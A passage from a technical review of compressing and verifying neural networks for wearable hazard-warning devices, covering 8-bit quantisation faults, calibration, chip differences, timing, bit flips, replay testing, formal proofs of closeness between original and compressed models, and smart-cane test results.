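| Version on the Raspberry Pi 4 | Detection time (ms) | Model size (MB) | Captures with a detection | Mean length error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1,929 | 41.7 | 50 of 50 | 0.82 |
| 8-bit, head at 32 bits | 1,406 | 15.1 | 50 of 50 | 1.12 |
| 8-bit throughout | 793 | 11.1 | 0 of 50 | – |

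The repair reduced the speed-up from 2.43 times to 1.37 times. The mean length error was 0.30 centimetres larger than at 32 bits, but with only seven cucumbers, chance could explain the difference (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to +0.83). The study did not measure average precision, so it provides little evidence of how the repaired detector would handle harder objects.

Another possible fix is for the network to output coordinates as fractions of the picture's width. Scores and coordinates would then both range from 0 to 1, and one 8-bit scale would keep scores accurate to about 0.002 and coordinates to about 1.3 pixels.

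*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports the same symptom in an 8-bit litter detector, which returned plausible boxes but a class score of zero at all 8,400 positions. The researchers did not trace the cause, which may have been different from the cause here.

Coarse outputs can also cause problems when the test scores are unchanged. *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) reports interviews with 30 specialists, several of whom described the same case of an object detector. Its metrics had not changed after compression, but the boxes jittered in a live demonstration. The team had quantised every layer, including the last, so a tiny movement could make a coordinate jump by a whole step. On a wearable, jitter could delay a warning if the software waits for overlapping boxes in several successive frames.

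### Calibration that cuts off the nearest objects

In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) built a person detector for drones that runs on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, the same computer the smart cane uses. The network has about 22,000 parameters. It outputs a number v, from which the software calculates a box's height in pixels as 8 × e^v.

The default calibration in their software library keeps a moving average of the largest value in each batch of sample data:

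new limit = 0.95 × old limit + 0.05 × largest value in the batch

Suppose the limit is 1.0, which corresponds to a person 22 pixels tall. The next batch contains someone close to the camera, 80 pixels tall, for whom v is 2.3, but the limit rises only to 1.065. The software on the device then clamps 2.3 to 1.065 and gives the person a box 23 pixels tall.

| Calibration | Average precision, boxes overlapping by a quarter | Average precision, boxes overlapping by half |
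|---|---|---|
| None (32-bit model) | 0.702 | 0.441 |
| Smallest and largest value (min–max) | 0.694 | 0.434 |
| Moving average | 0.361 | 0.063 |

The default calibration rule damaged the bounding boxes around the people closest to the camera. In a walking aid that judges distance from box size, the same fault would make the nearest obstacles seem far away. Min–max calibration avoids this fault but is sensitive to outliers, so engineers need to check which inputs produce the extreme values before deciding whether to keep them.

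In a variant of the network that carries information from one frame to the next, using more sample data for moving-average calibration lowered average precision from 0.274 with 40 clips to 0.228 with 100. Jafari and colleagues explain that each extra batch pulled the limit further towards common values. The standard procedure also left the variant's stored information at zero, as at the start of a recording, so the range calibrated for it was far too narrow for normal use. Min–max calibration with realistic stored values raised average precision to 0.543, compared with 0.548 in floating point. Sound or heart-rhythm detectors that carry information between windows could fail in the same way.

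Even without such a fault, two calibrations can produce different models. Rane quantised a large classifier, ResNet-50, twice with the same tool, calibrating it on a different set of 256 images each time. The two 8-bit models disagreed on 3.4 per cent of the test images. One changed 4.1 per cent of the original's decisions, but it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Two compact networks of the kind used on phones lost between 3 and 84 points, depending on the tool. The tools were on their standard settings, and careful tuning would probably reduce these losses. A manufacturer that recalibrates a detector for a software update still has a new model to test.

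### The same file on another chip

The same 8-bit model file can give different answers on different processors. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one image classifier with fixed quantization scales on a range of embedded and desktop hardware. Two processors that used the same kernel, the low-level routine for integer arithmetic, agreed on all 1,000 test pictures. Pairs with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965, although overall accuracy hardly changed. The 32-bit version gave identical answers on every pair tested.

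The sums inside a layer are exact because they use whole numbers. Kernels can differ when they scale a sum back to 8 bits. If the result is 106.5, one kernel may round it to 106 and another to 107, and later layers can amplify the difference. A proof that assumes one way of rounding may not hold for the other.

Some chips ignore the scales in the file. On a Qualcomm accelerator, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 per cent, yet the model compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which at least alerts the developer. Both chips worked properly with their manufacturers' own quantisation tools.

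Quantisation can also slow a network down. On a Cortex-A53 processor, Shin found that ResNet-50 took 680 milliseconds per picture in 32-bit form and 1,123 in 8-bit form. This processor lacks an instruction that multiplies and adds several small integers at once. The smart cane's computer has Cortex-A53 cores too, so its developers could not assume that quantisation would make the network faster. (A suitable 8-bit network can still run quickly there: the drone system processed about 32 frames a second.)

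### The code around the network

Before an image reaches the network, the camera's software adjusts its colours and sharpness and often compresses it. The application then resizes it and rescales the pixel values. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues ran the same classifier on several models of phone and found that 14 to 17 per cent of nearly identical images received a different label on at least one phone. Differences in image compression and in the camera's processing were major causes.

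A mistake in rescaling can be as harmful as a poor sensor. Suppose a network was trained on pictures in which black is −1 and white is 1, but the wearable's software supplies values from 0 to 1. The network then receives black as mid-grey, and every picture loses half its contrast. If the engineers also calibrated the 8-bit model's ranges on wrongly scaled pictures, the model may be inaccurate even after someone corrects the device's code. An earlier paper on the same deployment tool, also titled *AIPC* (2026), warns of severe losses when calibration data and real input are processed differently.

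Sound and motion signals have similar problems. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) mentions audio hardware that cuts off loud peaks, irregular timing between samples and hidden changes in number format. A nearby siren is loud, so cutting off the peaks would distort the most urgent sounds first.

The code that reads the network's output can go wrong as well. Rane notes that one common 8-bit format returns its scores as integers, and that a program expecting ordinary decimals will read the raw codes. For example, a score between 0 and 1 may be stored as

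q = round(256 × score) − 128

A score of 0.40 becomes q = −26. If the alarm threshold is 0.30 and the program compares it directly with q, only codes of 1 or more trigger an alarm. These correspond to scores above about 0.50, so the user gets no warning of hazards that score between 0.30 and 0.50. With an intended threshold of 0.50, the same mistake would have almost no effect, so a test at that setting would not reveal it.

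### Correct answers that come too late

A warning that comes too late counts as a miss, and comparing outputs does not reveal the delay. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image classifier with a 100-millisecond deadline on an embedded board far more powerful than most wearables. When the board was otherwise idle, the main processor took 14.5 milliseconds on average and returned 99 per cent of answers within 18.6 milliseconds.

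Swami then loaded the processor to 75 per cent, filled half the memory, opened four Bluetooth connections and wrote data to disk. The scores stayed the same, but the 99th percentile delay rose to 165.1 milliseconds, and at least a quarter of the answers missed the deadline. Averages can hide long delays. At a processor load of 25 per cent, the mean delay was 33.4 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 111.4.

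The same classifier always ran in under 11 milliseconds on the board's graphics processor. That version also used different software and 16-bit numbers, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of separate hardware.

Small delays can accumulate. Suppose a walking aid captures a picture every 400 milliseconds but needs 500 milliseconds to process one while it is also producing speech. If the software processes every picture in order, each waits 100 milliseconds longer than the one before. After 20 pictures, or about eight seconds, the network is processing a scene two seconds old while the user keeps walking. Discarding old pictures prevents the queue but gives the network fewer chances to detect each hazard.

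Heat and battery-saving modes can slow the processor too. Kaur and colleagues ran their repaired 8-bit system continuously for 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan. In a 21 °C room, the board reached 53 °C, well below the 80 °C at which it reduces its speed. The same 32-degree rise on a 40 °C day would bring it to 72 °C, and a closed case worn against the body would trap more heat. On another board, switching from a 15-watt to a 7-watt mode did not change the measurements but made the whole task take 2.4 times as long.

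### Faults in stored weights

Ageing, radiation or an unstable power supply can flip a bit in a device's memory. An 8-bit signed weight usually has a top bit worth −128 and seven others worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight +5 is stored as 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If the scale is 0.01, the weight the model uses changes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change it only to 0.04.

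A single flipped bit in the exponent of a 32-bit floating-point weight can change it from 0.05 to about 1.7 × 10^37. Quantising weights to 8-bit integers limits the error, because the stored value cannot leave the range from −128 to 127.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that a network tolerates such faults. The method was designed for deliberate attacks, but the proof also covers accidental flips, up to the number it assumes. The method replaces a weight with the range of values that the flips could produce, then calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every input in a chosen region. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, those flips cannot cause a misclassification in that region. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the method turns the question into an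 optimisation problem that a solver can answer exactly, given enough time.

The researchers tested it on networks for handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance, with up to 5,120 hidden neurons. They assumed the chip stores weights as integers but calculates in floating point, so their results do not apply directly to a chip that uses only integers. A simpler safeguard is a checksum, a short code calculated from all the stored weights. If the device recalculates a suitable checksum regularly, it can detect any single flipped bit in the stored weights, though not an error in the temporary values of a calculation.

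### Replaying inputs and testing the whole device

To find the source of a difference, engineers need to change one step at a time. They can begin by running recordings of raw sensor data through the original model and saving the output of every layer, the final scores and the warnings. The recordings should include very close obstacles and very loud sirens, because poor calibration is likely to clip the signals they produce.

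Tests of a converted model should also include borderline cases. For each original image classifier, Rane selected the 200 images whose two highest scores were closest together. Tests on these images detected all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions in the full test, and wrongly flagged none of the 27 that changed no decisions. Tests on 200 random images detected 38 of the 40. For a warning device, the closest equivalent would be recordings that score near the alarm threshold, although Rane tested only image classifiers.

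The engineers then replay the recordings on the exported 32-bit model. They should explain any changed decision before quantisation introduces further changes. They repeat the test on the compressed model, and finally on the deployed model running on the wearable's own chip. In this final test, the recordings should enter where sensor data normally arrives, so that the test includes resizing, rescaling and the alarm threshold.

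*ML-EXray* (2021) describes software that automates much of this. It records what happens on the device and in a reference program, then compares their accuracy. If accuracy has dropped, it also compares the outputs of each layer. But an 8-bit model can make different individual decisions from the original model with the same overall accuracy, so engineers should compare decisions whether or not accuracy has dropped.

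A simple measure of the difference at one layer is

e = ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖

where a is the list of the original model's outputs at that layer, b the corresponding list from the other model, and ‖a‖ the square root of the sum of squares. A sudden rise in e shows where to look. Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Compress and Compare*, built a visual tool for such comparisons across many compressed models.

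The measure e can be misleading if one layer's output mixes different quantities. In the cucumber detector's table, a step of 7.71 causes a typical rounding error of about 2.2 pixels in coordinates of several hundred, but it also rounds every score to zero. The value of e would still be around 1 per cent. Engineers should therefore calculate e separately for coordinates and scores.

Replayed recordings bypass the microphone or camera, so the finished device also needs live tests. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device receives controlled signals, such as sirens from a loudspeaker or obstacles moving towards its camera, while instruments record its response. The relevant delay runs from when the hazard becomes detectable to when the user feels or hears the warning. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Model Compression in Practice* build demonstrations that switch between the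 original and compressed models during use, which can expose faults such as jittering bounding boxes.

During these tests, the device should speak, transmit and record as it would in normal use, including when it is warm and its battery is low. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026) recommends that a device pass only if no score differs by more than 0.05 from its value on an idle device and the 99th percentile of the delay meets the deadline. The delay condition is too lenient for some wearables. The smart cane runs its network about 2.5 times a second, so if 1 per cent of answers were late, one would be late every 40 seconds on average. Testing a stricter limit of one late answer in 1,000 requires many thousands of measurements, because at that rate even 5,000 runs would contain only about five late answers.

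## What can be proved about a compressed network?

Unlike a test that replays recordings, a proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to record, provided engineers can describe the whole set of inputs mathematically. They can try to prove that the compressed network has a required property, or that it stays close to the original model.

A property concerns the compressed network alone. For an obstacle detector, the set X might contain every picture that differs from one recorded picture of a branch by at most two brightness levels at any pixel. The property might be a score of at least 0.50 for all of them. Closeness concerns both networks. For every input x in X,

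|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the original model's score, f′(x) the compressed model's score and ε the largest difference the engineers accept.

Neither claim implies the other. If the original scores the branch at 0.95 and the compressed model scores it at 0.60, the compressed model has the property but is not within 0.10 of the original. If both score it at 0.20, the compressed model is within 0.10 of the original but lacks the property, and the user hears no alert.

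### Writing the network as constraints

To prove a property, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds throughout X.

Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, encode a network for an SMT solver, a program that combines logical choices with arithmetic. Each neuron gets a variable a for its weighted sum and a variable y for its output. The weighted sums are linear equations. The activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, which the encoding expresses as a choice:

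(a ≥ 0 and y = a) or (a < 0 and y = 0)

Once the solver has picked an option for every neuron, it has only linear equations and inequalities left, which it can solve quickly. But 30 undecided neurons with two options each allow about a billion combinations, so a practical solver has to exclude many of them at once.

An integer network also rounds and clamps. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write the output of a hidden neuron as

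y = clamp(round(a); 0, C)

where a is the weighted sum measured in steps of the output scale and C is the largest integer allowed, such as 255. The lower limit of 0 does the work of ReLU. For the rounding, a solver can use an integer variable r with

a − 1/2 ≤ r ≤ a + 1/2

and for the clamping it chooses among three cases:

- r ≤ 0 and y = 0
- 0 < r < C and y = r
- r ≥ C and y = C

If a is 106.3, r must be 106. If a lies exactly halfway between two integers, both integers satisfy the inequalities. Engineers can add their chip's rounding rule, or allow both values so that the proof covers either rule. Allowing both may produce counterexamples that never occur on a real chip.

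Integer programming represents each choice with variables that must be 0 or 1. If r can never exceed 1,000, the constraint r ≤ 1000 × (1 − z) forces r to be 0 or less when z is 1 and has no effect when z is 0. An SMT solver can instead represent every number by its bits and every addition or multiplication by a logic circuit, which reproduces overflow exactly. Debbas and colleagues report that exact methods of both kinds require a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

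### Why the arithmetic matters

Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs may not hold on the chip. Suppose the last layer of a detector adds up 60 hidden values, each equal to 0.009. In exact arithmetic the score is 0.54, above the alarm threshold of 0.50. If the device stores hidden values in steps of 0.02, each value is less than half a step and rounds to 0, so the score is also 0. Usually some values round up and others round down, and much of the error cancels, but a proof must also cover the inputs for which it doesn't.

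Floating-point numbers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and different chips may add them in different orders and get different results.

Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that floating-point errors can undo the guarantees of a verified network. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) cite this result as one reason a proof made on a development computer may not hold on an embedded device. They list remedies including wide safety margins, models of one specific number format and exact real arithmetic, but consider all of these currently too inefficient for practical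 use.

A safety margin is simple to apply once someone has calculated it. If a proof in real arithmetic shows that the score is at least 0.55 throughout X, and a separate analysis shows that the total rounding error is at most 0.03, then the device's score is at least 0.52 throughout X.

MUC-G4, Li and Li's method, verifies a quantised network in real arithmetic. It rounds the weights, replacing 1.24 with 1.2, for example, but it does not round the values that pass between layers, so it could miss a serious fault. The 8-bit cucumber detector lost every score because its output scale was coarse, not because of its weights. An analysis of the weights alone could have certified that detector, whereas one that included the output's rounding would have exposed the fault.

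### How hard the problem is

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying a network whose weights are already in a fixed low-precision format is NP-complete, as it is for a network with exact fractions. The result covers fully connected ReLU networks and properties in the form of linear constraints, such as "score A is at least 0.5". Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because the network only has to run once. Finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no known method avoids this in every case.

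The proof that the problem is this hard translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n conditions, and each contributes a 1 if it holds and a 0 if it does not. A neuron that computes ReLU(sum − (n − 1)) then outputs 1 only if all of them hold. With three conditions, it gives 3 − 2 = 1 if all hold and 2 − 2 = 0 if one fails. The construction needs only simple numbers, such as 0, 1/2 and 1, so difficult cases remain even under coarse quantisation.

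Henzinger and colleagues (2021) proved that one version of the verification problem for quantised networks is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe contains much harder problems than NP. This suggested that quantisation makes verification harder, but Alsmann and colleagues point out that the result was only a lower bound and concerned properties that can refer to single bits. They prove a matching upper bound for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. The exact difficulty for general floating-point numbers remains open.

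They attribute the increase to the richer properties, but their own theorems show that it also requires the network to be given in full precision, with the bit width as a separate number. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, so a single input can be far longer than the description of the problem. If the weights are already stored at 8 bits, as on a wearable, the problem stays NP-complete even for properties about single bits.

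Alsmann and colleagues conclude that developers can build sound tools for quantised networks "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with tools for networks that use real numbers. This is compatible with Kushner and colleagues' complaint about speed, because two tools can have the same worst-case growth in running time while one takes a second and the other a week.

### Reusing the original's proof

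Each proof takes a lot of computation, so Li and Li try to reuse the original model's proof after compression. While their solver verifies the original, it records why each combination of active and inactive neurons cannot produce a violation. The states of a few neurons are often enough to show this. If no violation can occur while neuron 1 is inactive, for example, the solver can discard every combination in which it is inactive. A smallest set of neuron states that rules out a violation is called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

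After compression, the solver checks whether each core still rules out a violation. If a core no longer does, the solver searches the combinations that contain it. The result is therefore a new proof about the compressed network, and its validity does not depend on the two networks being similar, although similarity makes the search faster.

Li and Li quantised 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. About 94 per cent of the original proofs kept at least 95 per cent of their cores, and verification with proof reuse was on average 14 times faster than with a plain solver. They also pruned a fifth of the connections from eight small networks for handwritten digits, which preserved less of the proofs. Only 47 per cent kept at least four fifths of their cores, and 17 per cent kept a fifth or less. Verification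 was still nine times faster on average, but in three cases reuse made it much slower. Li and Li wrote the plain solver themselves and deliberately kept it simple, so these figures measure the benefit of reuse, not an advantage over the fastest available tools.

### Checking every input

If a network has few possible inputs, engineers can run the network on all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two research systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. The networks are a compressed version of a large table that gives the correct advice.

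| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share answered correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and list of exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers ran every entry in the table through the networks and made a list of the inputs that gave wrong answers, with the correct answer for each. The software checks this list first and runs the network only if the input is not on it. The combination therefore gives the table's advice for every entry, however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a longer list. At the measured 46 microseconds per answer, one pass over all 36 million inputs of the climbing system takes about half an hour.

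The guarantee holds only at the table's grid points. Real distances and speeds fall between them, and the software uses the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to continuous ranges for later work, though an earlier project on the same idea verified whole boxes between grid lines.

A camera has far too many possible inputs to check them all. A colour picture of 320 by 240 pixels contains 320 × 240 × 3 = 230,400 values of 8 bits each, or 1,843,200 bits, so there are 2^1,843,200 possible pictures, a number with about 555,000 digits. Even if each value in a single photograph may change by only one level, the number of variants has about 110,000 digits. There is also no table of correct answers for street scenes. The heart-rhythm detector needs only 100 intervals between beats, but if each took 8 bits, there would still be 2^800 possible inputs, a number with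 241 digits.

Exhaustive checking does suit the code that runs after the network. An 8-bit score has only 256 possible values, so testing them all would catch a program that compares the raw integer with a decimal threshold. If the software combines three successive scores before it warns the user, it has 16.8 million combinations to test, fewer than Christensen and colleagues checked.

### How far the scores can drift

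*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bounds the difference between two networks by tracking that difference from layer to layer, as several earlier tools do. Bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting usually gives a useless result, because it ignores how much the networks have in common.

Let y be the list of outputs from the previous layer of the original model and y′ the corresponding list from the compressed model. The next layer computes

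a = W y + b in the original and a′ = W′ y′ + b′ in the compressed model

where W and W′ are tables of weights and b and b′ are constants. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting W′ y, gives

a − a′ = (W − W′) y + W′ (y − y′) + (b − b′)

The term (W − W′) y is the error that this layer's changed weights introduce. The term W′ (y − y′) is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by the compressed weights. Both models receive the same input, so the error starts at zero. ReLU cannot enlarge the error. If both models' sums are positive, the error stays the same; if both are negative, it becomes zero; otherwise, it shrinks.

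For example, suppose compression changes the weights in a chain of two neurons from 1.24 and −2.35 to 1.2 and −2.4. Neither neuron adds a constant, only the first uses ReLU, and the input x lies between 0 and 1. The original's output lies between −2.914 and 0, and the compressed model's between −2.88 and 0. Subtracting the second range from the first gives bounds of −2.914 and 2.88 on the difference between the outputs.

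If the analyst follows the difference through the network, it is 0.04x after the first neuron, so at most 0.04. At the second neuron, the changed weight contributes between 0 and 0.05 × 1.24 = 0.062, and the earlier error contributes between −2.4 × 0.04 = −0.096 and 0. The difference therefore lies between −0.096 and 0.062. If the analyst keeps both contributions as formulas in x, they partly cancel, leaving 0.062x − 0.096x = −0.034x. This gives the exact range, from −0.034 to 0.

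In a larger network, many neurons may be active for some inputs and inactive for others. The analysis can then place only linear upper and lower bounds on the difference, and the gap between them tends to grow with each layer.

Rounding between layers adds a further error that SimCert's formulas leave out. If rounding changes each hidden value by up to 0.012, a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of 0.1 could accumulate an error of up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.12, and clamping could add much more.

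Developers can use a limit on the difference between the two models' scores to guarantee which inputs will still trigger warnings. If the scores differ by at most 0.05 throughout X, every input in X that the original model scored at 0.55 or more still reaches the warning threshold of 0.50. If developers lower the compressed model's threshold to 0.45, every input in X that triggered a warning in the original model still does, though some other inputs may now trigger one too.

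### Bounds that include rounding

QEBVerif, published by Zhang, Song and Sun in 2023, bounds the difference between a network and its integer version. It first calculates ranges quickly and, if these are too wide, tightens them with integer programming. It also has a symbolic mode that keeps linear formulas, as in the example above. Debbas and colleagues compared that mode, without the tightening, with their own zonotope-based method.

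A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre and a sum of unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Suppose u = 2 + e and v = 1 + e, where e is the same unknown in both. If we treat the ranges of u and v separately, u lies between 1 and 3 and v between 0 and 2, so v − u could be anything from −3 to 1. The zonotope keeps e in both expressions, so e cancels and v − u is exactly −1.

Rounding a sum a that stays within the clamping limits adds one unknown e, so the output is y = a + 0.5e. If the sum can pass a limit, Debbas and colleagues enclose the staircase of possible outputs in a sloping strip and prove that no narrower strip of this kind contains it. A more precise version adds constraints such as 0 ≤ y ≤ C and solves a linear optimisation problem at the end.

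They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, always around the same input point. The table gives the average width of the range that each method guarantees for the difference between the outputs. These outputs rate possible manoeuvres and are not scores between 0 and 1.

| Largest change to each input | Plain zonotope | Zonotope with constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
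| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotope took about 0.002 seconds on average, the constrained zonotope 0.38 seconds and QEBVerif 0.56 seconds. The constrained zonotope gave the tightest limits for the two smallest regions, mainly because it did much better at 6 bits. QEBVerif gave tighter limits for larger regions.

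All three methods deteriorate quickly as the permitted change grows. When it grew from 0.012 to 0.102, less than ninefold, the constrained zonotope's range became 500 times wider. At a change of 0.074, both zonotope versions gave almost the same width for 6 bits as for 10, although 6-bit rounding is 16 times coarser, so their bounds there must depend mostly on the size of the region and hardly on quantisation. This is probably because they analyse the two networks separately, so the approximation errors at the activation functions cannot cancel. Sharing the unknowns for the input made almost no difference to the average.

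### Guarantees for most inputs

SimCert offers a weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues argue that a worst-case proof is too strict because a single bad input makes it fail, so it cannot distinguish a model that deviates on 0.5 per cent of inputs from one that deviates on 10 per cent. They therefore ask whether the difference stays within ε for at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume.

The method also covers pruning, which earlier tools of this type could not handle because removing neurons leaves tables of different sizes. SimCert replaces each removed neuron with a placeholder that always outputs zero. If three neurons output 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 in the original and pruning removes the second, the padded version outputs 0.8, 0 and 0.5. The outputs differ only by the second neuron's 0.1, which a weight of 2 in the next layer turns into 0.2. The remaining weights are identical in both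 networks, so the lost outputs are the only source of error. This is no longer true if engineers train the network further after pruning, because that changes the remaining weights.

To estimate the share γ, SimCert combines the linear limits on the difference with an inequality from probability theory. Li and colleagues give an example with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference δ between the networks satisfies

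0.09x − 0.45 ≤ δ ≤ 0.03x + 0.40

and the question is how often δ stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

Hoeffding's inequality, which an earlier method called PROVEN uses, limits how often a quantity strays from its mean, given only the range it can take. For a linear function with slope c of an input whose range has length K, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / (K²c²))

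The upper limit has a mean of 0.40, so t is 0.10. With c = 0.03 and K = 2, the probability of passing 0.5 is at most exp(−5.56) = 0.004. The lower limit has a mean of −0.45, so t is 0.05. With c = 0.09 and the same K, the probability of passing −0.5 is at most exp(−0.154) = 0.857. The guaranteed share is 1 − 0.004 − 0.857 = 0.139.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² and the largest deviation from the mean, M:

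exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. For the upper limit, σ² is 0.0003 and M is 0.03, which gives exp(−3.85) = 0.021. For the lower limit, σ² is 0.0027 and M is 0.09, which gives exp(−0.298) = 0.743. The guaranteed share rises to 1 − 0.021 − 0.743 = 0.236.

A direct calculation gives a much better guarantee. The upper limit never exceeds 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43, so it cannot pass 0.5. The lower limit stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.05/0.09 = −0.5556. That covers 1.5556 of the range's total length of 2, so the linear limits alone guarantee a share of 0.778. Both inequalities are loose here because they have to hold for many distributions besides an even spread. With dozens of varying inputs, the exact share is harder to calculate, so a quick inequality becomes more attractive. A low result from SimCert may still be due more to the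 looseness of the inequality than to any real difference between the networks.

The largest network in the experiments had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified small colour pictures (CIFAR-10). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues let 30 of the 1,024 pixels vary and looked for the largest change at which the guarantee still held.

| Neurons pruned | Permitted difference ε | All inputs | 99.99%, Hoeffding | 99.99%, Bernstein |
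|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01 per cent of the region made the permitted change only 9 to 20 per cent larger. For a safety device, the smaller region without exceptions may be the better choice. The radii do not fall steadily as pruning increases, because the permitted difference also grows. Pruning 15 per cent is light compared with the ImageNet experiments of Hooker and colleagues, where the marked losses in particular classes occurred at 70 and 90 per cent.

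The four methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much of the device's arithmetic they model:

| Method | Guarantee | Models rounding between layers | Networks in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEBVerif | Limits on the difference, for all inputs in a region | Yes | 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons |
| Zonotopes | Limits on the difference, for all inputs in a region | Yes | 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons |
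| MUC-G4 | A property of the compressed network, for all inputs in a region | No | Up to 784 inputs or 300 hidden neurons |
| SimCert | Limits on the difference, for a stated share of a region | No | Up to 3,072 inputs, about 10,000 hidden neurons |

### What a proof means for a warning device

Suppose developers prove that a compressed obstacle detector gives exactly the same warnings as the original on all 1,000 recorded hazards in their test set and on every slightly altered version of each. If the original missed 100 of those hazards, the compressed model misses them too. A proof that a compressed model stays close to the original can show that compression did no harm within the regions the proof covers, but it does not correct the original's errors.

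Proving a property avoids this problem if someone can state the property. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance system because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. But nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show an overhanging branch, so developers start from recorded pictures and ask how much each can change before the warning disappears.

The changes in these experiments are little like those that occur during a walk down a street. Varying 30 pixels and holding the rest fixed simulates a few faulty sensor cells. When a walker takes a step, every edge in the image moves, and pixels along the branch may change from dark bark to bright sky. Dusk and rain alter thousands of pixels together.

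A guarantee that covers 99.99 per cent of all possible pictures by volume could exclude every street scene the user will ever meet. A picture drawn uniformly at random from all possible pixel values is coloured noise. The number of pictures in the excluded 0.01 per cent has more than 554,000 digits, while a camera that processes 2.5 pictures a second for twelve hours a day takes about 400 million in ten years. The mismatch between volume and what the camera sees is less extreme inside a small region around one photograph, but 99.99 per cent by volume is still not the probability that the user will receive a warning.

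Engineers can choose more realistic regions. They might multiply every pixel of a recorded picture p by the same brightness factor s, with s between 0.5 and 1. The region {s × p} covers a range of lighting with only one unknown, and it is linear, so it fits the encodings above. It leaves out the extra noise of a camera in poor light. A small additional allowance at each pixel could cover that noise, but would make the limits looser.

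None of these experiments used an object detector, which would add steps to the proof. A detector scores hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, and other software then deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. A full proof would have to show that, for every input in the region, at least one remaining box scores above the threshold and overlaps the hazard sufficiently. That box may differ from one input to the next, and the overlap is a ratio of areas, which linear constraints cannot express exactly.

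Less needs to be proved if the device only has to warn that something is ahead. The deletion step normally keeps the highest-scoring box, so the device warns if any candidate reaches the threshold. It is therefore enough to prove that one chosen candidate near the branch stays above the threshold throughout the region. The encodings for ordinary classifiers can express this, although the network may still be too large for the solver.

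Detectors with few inputs are more promising. For the heart-rhythm detector, the main disturbance may be small errors in the timing of each beat. A developer could take every recording of fibrillation in the test set and try to prove that the classification stays the same if each interval between beats changes by up to 10 milliseconds. A failed proof would mean either that a counterexample exists or that the method's bounds are too loose, and an exact solver could sometimes determine which. The result would be a margin for each recorded episode, calculated for the integer network on the device. Such proofs cannot show how well those episodes represent future patients, which is a statistical question.

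## How often do wearable detectors miss hazards in tests?

The published test results for wearable and hand-held aids cannot be ranked because developers counted different things. The smart cane's developers counted encounters, most others counted objects or whole pictures, and one team counted words in a description.

### A smart cane indoors

Akarma and colleagues tested the 8-bit network in their cane on about 600 indoor encounters with five kinds of object, about 120 for each kind. Two people labelled the encounters independently and settled their disagreements afterwards. The last column of the table follows from the recall figures.

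| Object | Recall | Precision | Missed, of about 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.91 | 0.94 | 11 |
| Chair | 0.85 | 0.88 | 18 |
| Desk or table | 0.82 | 0.86 | 22 |
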